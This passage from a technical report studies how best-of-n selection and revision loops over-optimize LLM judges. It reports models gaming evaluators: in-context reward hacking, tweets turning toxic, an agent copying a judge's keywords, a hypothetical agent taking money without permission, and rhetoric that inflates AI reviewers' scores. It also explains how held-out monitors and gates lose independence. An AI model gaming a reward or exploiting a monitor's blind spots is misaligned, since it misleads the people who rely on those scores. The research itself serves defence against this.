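| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. On MNLI, they were wrong in 9.1 percent of the cases where all nine agreed, whereas independent judges would have been wrong in about 0.02 percent. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation only 0.05 higher than other pairs, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar.

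Some of this correlation may come from the labels. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in the measure of true quality looks exactly like an error shared by all evaluators, and people disagreed about many of Kohli's items. But even on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the effective number was only 2.67.

The comparison with the best single judge also assumes that the deployer knows which judge is best. On MNLI, the vote beat the nine judges' average accuracy of 67.5 percent by 4.5 points. A panel is a reasonable choice for a deployer with no labels, but a deployer with an audit set may do just as well with the best judge alone.

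Other recent comparisons also found no reliable gain from combining judges. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median score of several judges did not reliably beat the most accurate single judge on any of seven test sets. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a group of language-model judges averaged 86.0 percent over several benchmarks, compared with 88.6 percent for a single reward model with 8 billion parameters. The judges did better on tests of objective correctness, and the reward model did better on most of the others, which mainly involved subjective preferences.

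Shared knowledge gaps are one source of these common errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models answered legal questions rather than judging answers. A vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself, and so overrates models that are less accurate than it is. A judge that shares the base model's misconceptions is therefore a poor choice for best-of-n.

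*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares panels with debates, in which several copies of one model play different roles and discuss the answers before deciding. It measures how often a verdict fails to reverse when the two answers swap places. In the harder of its two tests, all the answers to a question come from the same model, as in best-of-n.

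| Judges | Inconsistent verdicts, easy test | Inconsistent verdicts, hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Strong panel: best member → panel | 7.2% → 6.7% | 25.0% → 24.5% |
| Weaker panel: best member → panel | 13.3% → 11.6% | 41.5% → 40.0% |
| Debate, Qwen3 4B: single judge → debate | 12.9% → 33.4% | 38.6% → 65.1% |
| Debate, Qwen3 30B: single judge → debate | 18.0% → 26.1% | 64.9% → 51.8% |

Panels made the verdicts slightly more consistent, while debates made them less consistent in three of four cases. This is weak evidence about over-optimization, because a judge that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly consistent but inaccurate and easy to exploit. The debates also used only two fairly small models, so stronger debaters might do better.

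### SLOP: fitting the weights on labelled examples

If some evaluators are much better than others, weighting them equally wastes information. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* fits the weights on a small audit set. Its *sharpened logarithmic opinion pool* (SLOP) combines several "experts", each of which may be a reward model or an ordinary language model. A reward model contributes its score, and a language model contributes the log-probability it assigns to the response.

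If sᵢ(y) is expert i's log-score for response y and wᵢ is its weight, the pool gives y a probability proportional to

exp( w₁s₁(y) + w₂s₂(y) + … + w_m s_m(y) ).

Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so an expert with a positive weight can nearly rule out a response by assigning it a very low probability. The weights don't have to add up to 1 and can be negative.

The fitting procedure works as follows:

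1. The base model generates candidates for each prompt in the audit set, and the deployer labels their true quality.
2. Every expert scores every candidate. The base model is expert 1.
3. All weights start at 1.
4. For each prompt, the procedure gives each candidate a selection probability proportional to exp(Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ − s₁). It subtracts s₁ because likely responses already appear more often among the candidates.
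5. It calculates the average true quality under these probabilities, subtracts a small penalty for large weights if needed, and changes the weights in the direction that raises the result.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5, 500 times in the experiments.

In use, the system either draws a response with these probabilities or returns the one with the highest weighted score. The method is essentially HedgeTune when the base model's weight is fixed at 1 and there is a single reward model whose weight can't be negative.

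The main test used the GSM8K school mathematics problems, with four small language models as experts and no reward model. Each expert's log-score was its average log-probability per token. The researchers fitted the weights on 200 problems and tested them on the other 1,119. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over pools of 20 to 200 candidates. Plain best-of-n uses a single expert or the simple sum of all four, whichever did best.

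| Base model | Random response | Equal weights | Best plain best-of-n | SLOP, random draw | SLOP, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 43.7 | 55.5 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 44.1 | 56.0 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.6 | 71.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.3 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

For the three weaker base models, fitted weights beat equal weights by 5 to 10 points and the best plain method by 1 to 3. Much of the gain came from relying on the strongest expert, Phi-3.5-mini. When Gemma wrote the responses, the fitted weights were 33.9 for Phi-3.5-mini, 10.2 for Qwen3, 2.6 for Qwen2 and about zero for Gemma. But a single random response from Phi-3.5-mini was more accurate than anything SLOP selected from the other models' responses. A deployer who can run Phi-3.5-mini as an expert would therefore get more accurate answers by having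 it write them, and in that case fitted weights were no better than equal ones.

The weights also changed with the base model. Gemma's weight was −9.4 for responses from Qwen2 but +4.7 for responses from Phi-3.5-mini. Such weights therefore have to be refitted whenever the base model changes. A negative weight can be appropriate for a weak expert that shares errors with a stronger one, because subtracting the weak expert's score cancels part of the shared error.

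An evaluator that tends to score wrong answers higher can still be useful if it is given a negative weight. In the earlier test on science questions with pictures (ScienceQA), the fitted weight became negative once the artificial evaluator's accuracy fell below about 40 percent, roughly the level of guessing. The pool then became more accurate as the evaluator got worse, because the answer it scored highest was increasingly likely to be wrong. This was an easy case for pooling, as the artificial errors were random and unrelated to the base model's mistakes. A later section covers *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, which also changes the weights of several scores, in robot control.

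### Asking one judge several times

A deployer with only one judge can average several of its scores for the same response. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, calculate

R = (1/CK) · Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g) φ(v_g),

where C is the number of criteria, K is the number of times the judge scores each criterion, p(v_g) is the probability that the judge gives grade v_g, and φ(v_g) is the numerical value of that grade. The innermost sum replaces the judge's most likely grade with its average grade. If a judge gives a 15 with probability 0.6 and a 12 with probability 0.4, an ordinary system records 15, while this one records 13.8. The finer scores help because ordinary grades produced ties in 27 percent of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an AI agent carries out on a computer's command line.

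With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, Kwok and colleagues measured how often a successful attempt at a task scored higher than a failed one:

- Raising the number of possible grades from 1 to 20 increased accuracy from 73.1 to 77.5 percent, with no extra calls to the judge.
- Raising the number of repeats from 1 to 16 increased it from 74.7 to 77.4 percent.
- Combining three criteria gave 78.3 percent, compared with 75.2 to 76.4 percent for each criterion alone.

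Three criteria thus achieved about as much as 16 repeats with far fewer calls. Repeating a judgment averages out only the part of the error that varies between repeats. If half of the error's variance stays the same every time, 16 repeats are worth only 1.9 independent ones by the formula for the effective number. For example, a judge that scores confident language too highly will do so on every repeat. Separate criteria can do better because each directs the judge to a different aspect of the work, although a general bias may still affect all of them. The experiment measured accuracy on a fixed sample of attempts, so it doesn't show whether either method delays over-optimization in a large pool.

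Setting the criteria in advance also helps. Feng and colleagues had the judge write one grading guide per question and use it for every pair of answers, which reduced inconsistent verdicts by 16.1 percent.

### The cost in evaluator calls

Scoring n candidates with m evaluators, C criteria and K repeats takes n · m · C · K calls. Comparing every pair of candidates once takes n(n−1)/2 calls. Kwok and colleagues reduce this number by first comparing each candidate with two others, in a ring, and then comparing all candidates only with the k leaders. The total is n + k(n−k) + k(k−1)/2 comparisons.

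| Method | Calls for 32 candidates |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 32 |
| Five reward models | 160 |
| Nine judges | 288 |
| One judge, every pair | 496 |
| One judge, comparisons with three leaders | 122 |
| The same, with three criteria and 16 repeats | 5,856 |

A small reward model takes little compute to run, since it only reads the response. A judge that writes out its reasoning can take as much compute as generating another candidate, so a panel of such judges may use several times as much compute as generating the candidates.

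*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the number of model calls by putting three scoring layers on one shared network, which takes little more compute than a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, this reduced over-optimization compared with a single reward model. But the three layers use the same features, so they are likely to share even more errors than the members of a fine-tune ensemble do.

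Adding judges from current model families also brings diminishing returns. In Kohli's data, five judges were equivalent on average to 1.96 independent judges, compared with 2.18 for all nine. With 32 candidates, the last four judges would add 128 calls and the equivalent of about a fifth of an independent judge.

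## Limiting the number of feedback rounds

Most of the measures so far choose among responses that the base model writes independently. In sequential revision, the model writes each new response using the previous one and an evaluator's comments on it. A deployer can limit over-optimization by choosing when to stop the revisions.

### How revision exploits a score

In each feedback round, the system adds the latest version, its score and the evaluator's suggestions to the model's *context window*, the text that the model can read while generating. A version that the model would almost never write from the original prompt can become likely once the context includes two drafts and a request for more vivid detail. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), researchers often call this kind of adaptation in-context reinforcement learning. Over-optimization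 that arises in this way is *in-context reward hacking*.

Feedback can lead the model straight to the evaluator's errors, whereas best-of-n finds them only by chance. If a judge overrates sensory detail, its comments cause the model to add more, the next version scores higher, and the next comments may have the same effect. The KL formula for best-of-n doesn't apply because each draft depends on the one before, so there is no simple way to convert five rounds of feedback into an equivalent n.

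The idea goes back to *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who distinguish two mechanisms of reward hacking. In *output refinement*, the model keeps rewriting the same text. In their experiment, a model repeatedly revised tweets to get more engagement from simulated readers, and the tweets became more toxic. In *policy refinement*, the model changes its general way of working in response to feedback. For example, an agent that can't pay a bill because the account is short of money might start taking money from another account without permission.

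*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a more recent case in which an agent repeatedly changed itself to raise its scores from a judge. The judge gave higher scores for certain keywords, and the agent imitated that vocabulary instead of becoming more precise. Nothing in the history of changes had pointed the agent to this weakness.

### Essays revised for a judge

The tweet experiment measured toxicity, a side effect that the score did not cover. In the essay study, a separate group led by Jane Pan examined whether revision also harms the quality that the judge is supposed to measure.

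The experiment started with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a model acted as the author and another as the judge. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar and punctuation, depth of ideas, detail and style, gave an overall score and suggested changes. The author then rewrote the essay. This continued for five rounds, first with GPT-3.5 in both roles and then with GPT-4.

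The researchers also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to grade the essays by the same criteria. Three of them graded each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same series. An *offline judge*, the same model with the same criteria, also scored each version on its own, but its scores did not influence the revisions.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. After revision, the judge's scores were much higher than the human ones, and in the last round the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Both scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, human scores levelled off after one round or fell in the last few. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also too high, but the gap was smaller and the human scores were rising towards the end.

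The offline judge's scores stayed close to human scores, so the inflation came from the judge taking part in the conversation, not simply from using a language model to grade essays.

### Shared and separate context

Pan and colleagues also varied whether the author and the judge each saw one or three earlier rounds, which gave four combinations and 92 series of essays per model. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores clearly diverged from the human ones when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one role saw more rounds than the other, the gap was not statistically significant.

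The study suggests that two copies of a model that read the same history misread the criteria in the same way. The copy writing the essay then exploits a misreading that the judge shares. But each combination had only 23 essays, so a gap that was not statistically significant may still be real. The same model also always filled both roles, so the study did not test a judge from another model family.

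The results suggest that an easy precaution is to start a new conversation for the judge in every round and show it only the task, the criteria and the current version. Pan and colleagues did not test this directly, because their offline judge gave no feedback. A fresh judge whose comments guide the revisions could still make errors that the author learns to exploit.

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts, then had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them in fresh conversations. The table shows precision (the share of reported errors that matched planted ones), recall (the share of planted errors found) and F1, which combines the two.

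| Reviewer sees | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the text, in a new session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| The full session, first review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| The text and the original request, in a new session | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| The full session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Reviewing in a new session worked clearly better than reviewing a second time in the old one. Its advantage over a single review in the old session was within the margin of error. Song had earlier claimed otherwise, but withdrew the claim after excluding a run whose records he could not verify. The comparison with the second review is also flawed because the two conditions used different review languages. A fresh context therefore seems most useful when a loop runs for more than one round, though the experiment measured how well the model found errors and involved no revisions.

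### Revision loops with current models

Judges' scores still rise over several rounds with much stronger models. In *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman et al., 2026), GPT-5.6 drafted patent applications for nine inventions and revised them four times. A separate judge scored each draft from 1 to 10. In one condition the model received the judge's report, and in the other it was only asked to improve the draft.

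| Reasoning setting | First draft | After four rounds without the report | After four rounds with the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 5.43 | 6.33 | 6.71 |
| Extra-High | 6.26 | 6.73 | 7.18 |

At least half of the gain did not require feedback from the judge. The judge's reports added only about 0.4 points, but scores with them were still rising in round 4, after scores without them had levelled off.

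A patent attorney also graded 22 drafts. The judge's overall scores were 1.85 points higher on average, which would matter little if both ranked the drafts in the same order. Their rankings nearly matched for the figures, with a correlation of 0.83, but the correlation was only 0.10 for the strength of the claims, which define what the patent protects. Further rounds could therefore raise the judge's score for the claims without improving them by the attorney's standards, and Koike-Akino and colleagues warn against treating higher judge scores as evidence of better professional quality.

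*AppliedScientist* (2026) gives a more optimistic account. An AI system revised 30 research papers using an AI reviewer's comments, and the reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53 for the best revision of each paper. The paper concludes that the improvement was genuine because a second AI reviewer's scores also trended upward. But choosing each paper's best revision by the first reviewer's score introduces the winner's curse, and two AI reviewers may favor the same superficial changes.

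Such changes affect AI reviewers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 machine-learning papers with instructions to preserve the methods, results and meaning. Five AI reviewers then graded them. Emphasising favourable comparisons more raised the overall score by 0.29 points on average and by up to 0.93, depending on the rewriter and reviewer. Repeating a rewrite that combined several such changes brought smaller gains after the second pass. A second pass guided by the reviewer's comments did not consistently help more than an unguided one.

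A cap of two or three rounds would not prevent this kind of exploitation, because much of it happens in the first rewrite. In the programming experiment by Chen and colleagues, where two tests per problem had wrong expected outputs, the largest drop in accuracy also came at the first revision for most of the six models. After that, GPT-5 tended to satisfy whichever test it had just seen and to undo the change when a correct test came up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often added new errors to old ones. A cap would have limited Claude's later losses, but only correct tests could have prevented the initial drop.

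### Repair and damage

Whether another round helps depends on how often a revision fixes a wrong answer and how often it spoils a right one. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, turn this into a simple model. Let a be the *repair rate*, the probability that a revision makes a wrong answer right, and d the *damage rate*, the probability that it makes a right answer wrong. If a share Q of the answers is correct and the system revises all of them, the new share is

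Q′ = (1 − d)·Q + a·(1 − Q).

The change is a(1 − Q) − dQ, which is positive only if Q is below the break-even point a/(a + d).

Suppose 70 percent of the answers are correct, and each feedback round repairs 20 percent of the wrong answers and spoils 10 percent of the correct ones. Out of 100 answers, the first round repairs 6 of the 30 wrong ones and spoils 7 of the 70 correct ones, so accuracy falls to 69 percent even though the repair rate is twice the damage rate. At these rates, a round lowers accuracy whenever more than 66.7 percent of the answers are already correct, so the best number of rounds here is zero.

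If only 40 percent of the answers are correct at first, revision helps, but how long it helps depends on whether the repair rate stays the same. The rate will usually fall, because the easiest errors are fixed first. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, assuming a damage rate of 10 percent in every round.

| Rounds | 70% correct at first, repair rate stays at 20% | 40% correct at first, repair rate stays at 20% | 40% correct at first, repair rate halves each round |
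|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 69.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| 2 | 68.3 | 53.6 | 48.4 |
| 3 | 67.8 | 57.5 | 46.1 |
| 4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 42.9 |
| 5 | 67.2 | 62.2 | 39.3 |

In the last column, the repair rate is 20 percent in the first round, 10 percent in the second and 5 percent in the third. The break-even point therefore falls from 66.7 to 50 and then 33.3 percent. After one round, 48 percent of the answers are correct, which is just below the break-even point of 50 percent, so a second round still helps slightly. After two rounds, 48.4 percent are correct, which is well above 33.3 percent, so the loop should stop there. If 70 percent of the answers are correct at first, five rounds with a falling repair rate would reduce accuracy to 50.4 percent.

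The formula does not include the evaluator's scores. These can keep rising while Q falls, for example if revisions make wrong answers more convincing.

### Stopping after a fixed number of rounds

A fixed cap is the simplest rule. As with a cap on parallel candidates, a deployer can choose the best round using one half of the audit set and check that choice on the other half. This requires a quality label for every version, including the first, so five rounds on 200 prompts require 1,200 labels. The loop should return the version from the chosen round. If it returns the highest-scoring version instead, it becomes a form of best-of-n, which adds the winner's curse to any exploitation the feedback has already caused.

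Letting the model decide when to stop is a poor substitute for limiting the number of rounds. *RefineBench* (2025) tests how well models improve their own answers. Most models stopped after three or four rounds on average, although even the best score after five rounds was below 32 percent.

A single cap also treats every prompt alike. In the worked example, revising all the answers does harm when 70 percent are correct, but revising only the wrong ones would raise accuracy to 76 percent after one round and 90 percent after five. The remaining rules are meant to identify which answers need another round.

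### Stopping when a trusted check passes

Some tasks come with a check that the deployer trusts, such as a test suite, a compiler or a proof checker. The rule is to run the check on each version, revise the version if it fails, and return the first one that passes, so that further revision never puts a correct answer at risk.

In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) tested models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. A model wrote a program, the system ran the tests, and the model received the error message and tried again, up to three times. With early stopping, Llama 3.2 3B solved 57.3 percent of the 164 HumanEval programming problems on average, compared with 46.7 percent without revision.

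The table shows a single run on the same problems. In the forced version, the model also had to revise programs that had already passed.

| Round | Problems solved with early stopping | Fixes minus new failures when forced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | – |
| 1 | 90 | −7 |
| 2 | 92 | −9 |
| 3 | 93 | −13 |

When the model was forced to revise every program, including correct ones, each round broke more programs than it fixed. Without early stopping, the model broke 33 of the 76 programs that had been correct at first, and a stronger model specialized in programming broke 19 of 132. Revision solved 17 more problems once the system left correct programs alone. A deployer who saw only the forced results would miss this gain and conclude that revision should never happen.

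The repair rate also fell quickly in this run. The first round fixed 14 of 88 failing programs (16 percent), the second 3 percent and the third about 1 percent. Error messages that identified the problem, such as an undefined variable, led to many successful repairs. When a message indicated only that the output was wrong, the model fixed between 4 and 24 percent of the HumanEval programs, depending on the configuration.

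McAndrews used the benchmark's own tests both to stop the loop and to grade the result, so any program that passed the check counted as correct. In practice, a program can pass an incomplete test suite and still be wrong, and the loop then stops too early. If a faulty test rejects a correct program, the loop continues for further rounds, as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

### Stopping when the expected gain falls below its cost

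Many scores have no natural pass mark. A program may be correct but slow, for instance, and another round might make it faster. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, weigh the likely improvement against the price of a round. Let x be the best score so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, c the cost of a round, and v the value of a perfect score in the same currency. Another round is worth its cost if

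v · (expected best score after the round − x) > c.

For example, with a cost of $0.01 and a value of $1, the loop should continue only if the expected gain exceeds 0.01.

The method works as follows:

1. Run the loop on sample tasks for a fixed number of rounds and record the scores.
2. Fit a curve that predicts the next score from the best score so far.
3. Find the score above which the expected gain is no longer worth the cost.
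4. In use, keep the best version and stop once its score reaches this threshold or the maximum number of rounds is up.

Hammar and colleagues prove that a single threshold is optimal in every round if a higher current score leads to a higher next score and the expected improvement shrinks as the score rises.

They tested the rule on EffiBench, a set of programming tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1 and GPT Codex Mini 5.1. Programs that failed their tests scored 0, and the rest were scored on running time and memory use. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four of ten rounds, while the cost grew steadily. They fitted the thresholds on 50 tasks and tested them on 50 others. For all three models and four values of v, the rule balanced score and cost better than any fixed number of rounds from one to six. It also beat an earlier adaptive method.

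This rule saves money, but it does not protect against an inaccurate score. The calculation treats every gain in x as real, and keeping the highest-scoring version means that x can never fall, even if true quality does. In the experiment, tests and measurements determined the score, so there was little to exploit. With a judge's score, the threshold would give the most rounds to the responses that the judge scores lowest, including good ones that it underrates.

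### Stopping when true quality is likely to fall

Wu and colleagues apply the break-even point to each answer separately. They replace Q with b, the estimated probability that the current answer is correct:

1. On an audit set, record a judge's repeated verdicts on each answer, and estimate how often it accepts right and wrong ones.
2. Label up to 300 pairs of answers before and after revision to estimate the repair rate a and the damage rate d.
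3. In use, ask the judge several times whether the current answer is acceptable, and update b from its votes by Bayes' rule.
4. If a(1 − b) is greater than d·b, revise the answer, set b to (1 − d)b + a(1 − b) and return to step 3. Otherwise return the answer.

Even a mediocre judge can make the feedback loop useful if the system revises only the answers the judge rejects. In the example with 70 percent correct answers, suppose the judge votes once per answer and accepts 80 percent of the right ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones. An accepted answer is correct with probability 0.56/0.65, or 86 percent, which is above the break-even point of 66.7 percent, so the system returns it. A rejected answer is correct with probability 0.14/0.35, or 40 percent, so the system revises it. After one round, 72.8 percent of all answers are correct, compared with 70 percent without revision and 69 percent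 if the system revises everything.

The method fails if the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones. For that case, Wu and colleagues propose a fallback that does not use the estimated rates. It keeps the first answer unless a revision gets at least five more acceptances out of eight votes.

They tested both rules with up to five rounds and eight votes per round. Most settings were stress tests with very high damage rates. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers. The first five rows cover school mathematics, and the last two cover competition mathematics and software tool use.

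| Setting | No revision | Five forced rounds | Estimated gain | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, favourable | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, stress | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, stress | 87.5 | 7.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Mistral 7B, stress | 50.7 | 4.7 | 46.3 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, stress | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |
| MATH-500 | 79.8 | 15.0 | 79.8 | 79.6 |
| BFCL | 81.2 | 37.2 | 78.2 | 81.0 |

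The paper emphasizes the second row, where the estimated-gain rule ended 60.6 points above five forced rounds. The rule beat no revision by only 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error. In five of the seven settings, it did no better than keeping the first answer. The worst result was with Llama 3 8B, where the judge accepted right answers only about 3 percentage points more often than wrong ones. This made the estimates useless, and the system kept revising answers it should have returned.

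In the favourable setting, the cautious methods did worse than five forced rounds, by 3 points for the estimated-gain rule and 6.5 points for the fallback. A better judge alone does not make forced revision safe. With a judge whose acceptance rates for right and wrong answers differed by about 80 points, five forced rounds still reduced accuracy on school mathematics from 72.7 to 9.7 percent.

These experiments used small, fairly old models, and the stress tests made revision worse than it would normally be. Current models may have far lower damage rates. Wu and colleagues also assume that the repair and damage rates stay roughly constant, but in McAndrews's figures the repair rate collapses after one round. A deployer could estimate the rates separately for each round, but this would require more labels.

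### When later rounds matter most

The results so far favour short loops, but some tasks need longer ones. In *GameAnything*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to add content to existing computer games, based on references such as films, photographs or stories. After the first attempt, an independent critic examined recorded gameplay and reported what was missing or broken, and the agent revised its work. A separate evaluation system then scored the results out of 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.87 with human scores on 40 submissions.

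Qwen3.8-Flash, a fairly cheap model, started at 35.2 points and gained only 0.8 points after one round but 14.8 after three. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 1.1 points after one round and 7.6 after three. A deployer who stopped because the first round brought little gain would have missed nearly all of the improvement. Both adaptive rules above could make this mistake, because each decides whether to continue based on the expected gain from just one more round.

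The late gains may reflect extra time and information as well as extra rounds. On 98 of the 125 tasks, the first revision lasted 40 minutes, while later ones lasted 60 minutes and also gave the agent lessons from earlier tasks. The loop also had safeguards that an essay judge lacks, since the critic based its reports on actual gameplay and the system kept a list of features that had worked before and needed rechecking.

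For large projects with this kind of feedback, a deployer should test at least three rounds before setting a cap, and compare the cost with that of a better base model. Qwen3.8-Flash reached 50.0 points after three rounds at $1.90 per task, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 51.4 points on its first attempt for $0.26.

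## Keeping one judge out of the loop, or rotating judges

When a model revises its work to satisfy a judge, that judge's scores can't show whether the work is still improving. Another judge may show it, provided that the two make different errors. Let the *loop judge* be the evaluator whose scores select responses or guide revisions. A deployer can use other judges in these ways:

- A *monitor* scores some of the outputs, but its scores only go into a log for the deployer.
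- A *gate* checks the output that the loop judge favours and can reject it. The system then tries again, falls back on an earlier version or returns no answer.
- In a *rotation*, each request or feedback round has a different loop judge.

Only the monitor is strictly a held-out judge, because its scores never influence which response the user receives. It doesn't prevent exploitation by itself, so its value depends on what the deployer does when the two judges' scores diverge.

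### How a held-out judge loses its independence

Every retry gives a bad response another chance to pass the gate, as with an acceptance threshold in best-of-n. If the gate wrongly accepts 10 percent of bad responses, the chance that at least one passes is 19 percent with two bad responses and 65 percent with ten. With many retries, the gate becomes a second selector, and the bad response that passes is one that both judges overrate.

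Feedback from the gate makes this worse. In the system that *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes, one model rewrites an agent's instructions and another, called the Teacher, approves or rejects each rewrite. After a rejection, the first model receives the Teacher's objections and can revise up to three times. The paper acknowledges that a rewrite that passes on the third attempt may be an improvement, or may only be better at satisfying the Teacher.

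A monitor can also lose its independence if it is used to select the system, as when a deployer tries twenty versions and keeps the one with the best score from the held-out judge.

### The reusable holdout

Statisticians have the same problem with a *holdout set*, the data an analyst keeps back for testing. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated it with 20,000 artificial examples, half for training and half for testing. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no rule could predict the labels with more than 50 percent accuracy. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both halves, by at least one standard deviation. The analyst then predicted each label by a majority vote of the 500 most strongly correlated attributes, and these predictions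 appeared to be over 63 percent accurate on both halves.

About 5 percent of random attributes, or 500 out of 10,000, pass both tests by luck. Each has a slight accidental correlation with the holdout labels, and the vote adds up these correlations. The holdout half can't be used to detect the error because the analyst has already used it to choose the attributes.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called *Thresholdout*, which stands between the analyst and the holdout set:

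1. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as the accuracy of a rule.
2. The algorithm calculates it on both the training set and the holdout set.
3. If the two values are close, it returns the training value, so the analyst learns only that they agree.
4. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the holdout value with some noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
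5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In the experiment with random labels, this prevented the false result. A second algorithm, *SparseValidate*, answers only yes or no and stops after a set number of failed checks. It works because short answers leave little to adapt to. Before the hundredth question, the 99 earlier answers could form 2⁹⁹ different sequences without a limit on failures, but only 161,800 if at most three are failures.

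The following table applies this counting argument to a test set. It gives the number of items that are enough for every measured average to be within 0.05 of the true one with 95 percent probability.

| Use of the test set | Items needed |
|---|---|
| One question | about 740 |
| 100 questions, all fixed in advance | about 1,700 |
| 100 questions that depend on earlier answers, at most 3 failures | about 3,800 |
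| 100 questions that depend on earlier answers, no limit on failures | about 14,600 |

The theorem's guarantee covers chance errors in a random sample of items, not a judge's consistent biases, so it doesn't prove that a held-out judge is safe to reuse. It does suggest giving the loop as little of that judge's output as possible, for example a single yes-or-no verdict at the end, which reveals far less than a score and comments in every round.

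Hu and Tang tested both a separate audit and a gate in their loops that rewrite instructions. The audit scored the first and latest instructions on 64 items the loop had not used. It took a tenth as many evaluations as the loop and removed the average bias from the reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points, as much as a typical gain. The gate picked the best rewrite on one half of the selection items and accepted it only if it also beat the old instructions on the other half. It offered little protection with only 16 items, which the loop reused in every round. The gated runs ended 1.6 points below the ungated ones, a difference within the margin of error.

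### Setting up a held-out judge

1. Choose a model from a different family than the base model and the loop judge.
2. Compare its verdicts with human ones before relying on it. *PersonalPlan* (2026), which evaluates AI-written study plans, accepted its judges only if they agreed well enough with two human raters on 100 samples (a kappa of at least 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).
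3. Keep the held-out judge's rubric, scores and comments out of everything that the base model and the loop judge receive.
4. Don't tell the held-out judge which version is newer, and vary the order in which it reads them. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on getting content into AI-generated answers, recommends both precautions.
5. On a random sample of requests, log both judges' scores for the final output and for a first draft or unselected response.
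6. Before starting, decide how large a gap stops the loop and which version the system then returns.

The raw difference between the two scores is a poor trigger because some judges are simply stricter. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets its thresholds separately for each judge and task, since judges use different parts of a scale from 0 to 10. A deployer can instead track how much the gap has grown:

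growth of the gap = (loop judge's gain since the first draft) − (held-out judge's gain since the first draft).

Judges from different model families can still make the same errors, as Kohli's panel of nine judges showed. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 93.6 percent of runs when deciding whether an AI agent had cheated. People also labelled a small set of mostly difficult runs. The two judges agreed on 23 of these, but people reached the same verdict on only 18 of those. Both judges may therefore be wrong even when the gap between them is small.

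### An example over six rounds

Suppose a model revises its answers to 100 audit prompts six times, and both judges score every version from 1 to 10. The deployer has decided to stop when the gap between their scores has grown by more than 0.5 and to return the previous round's version.

| Round | Loop judge | Held-out judge | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 6.0 | 5.2 | – |
| 1 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 0.1 |
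| 2 | 7.3 | 6.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 6.0 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 1.9 |

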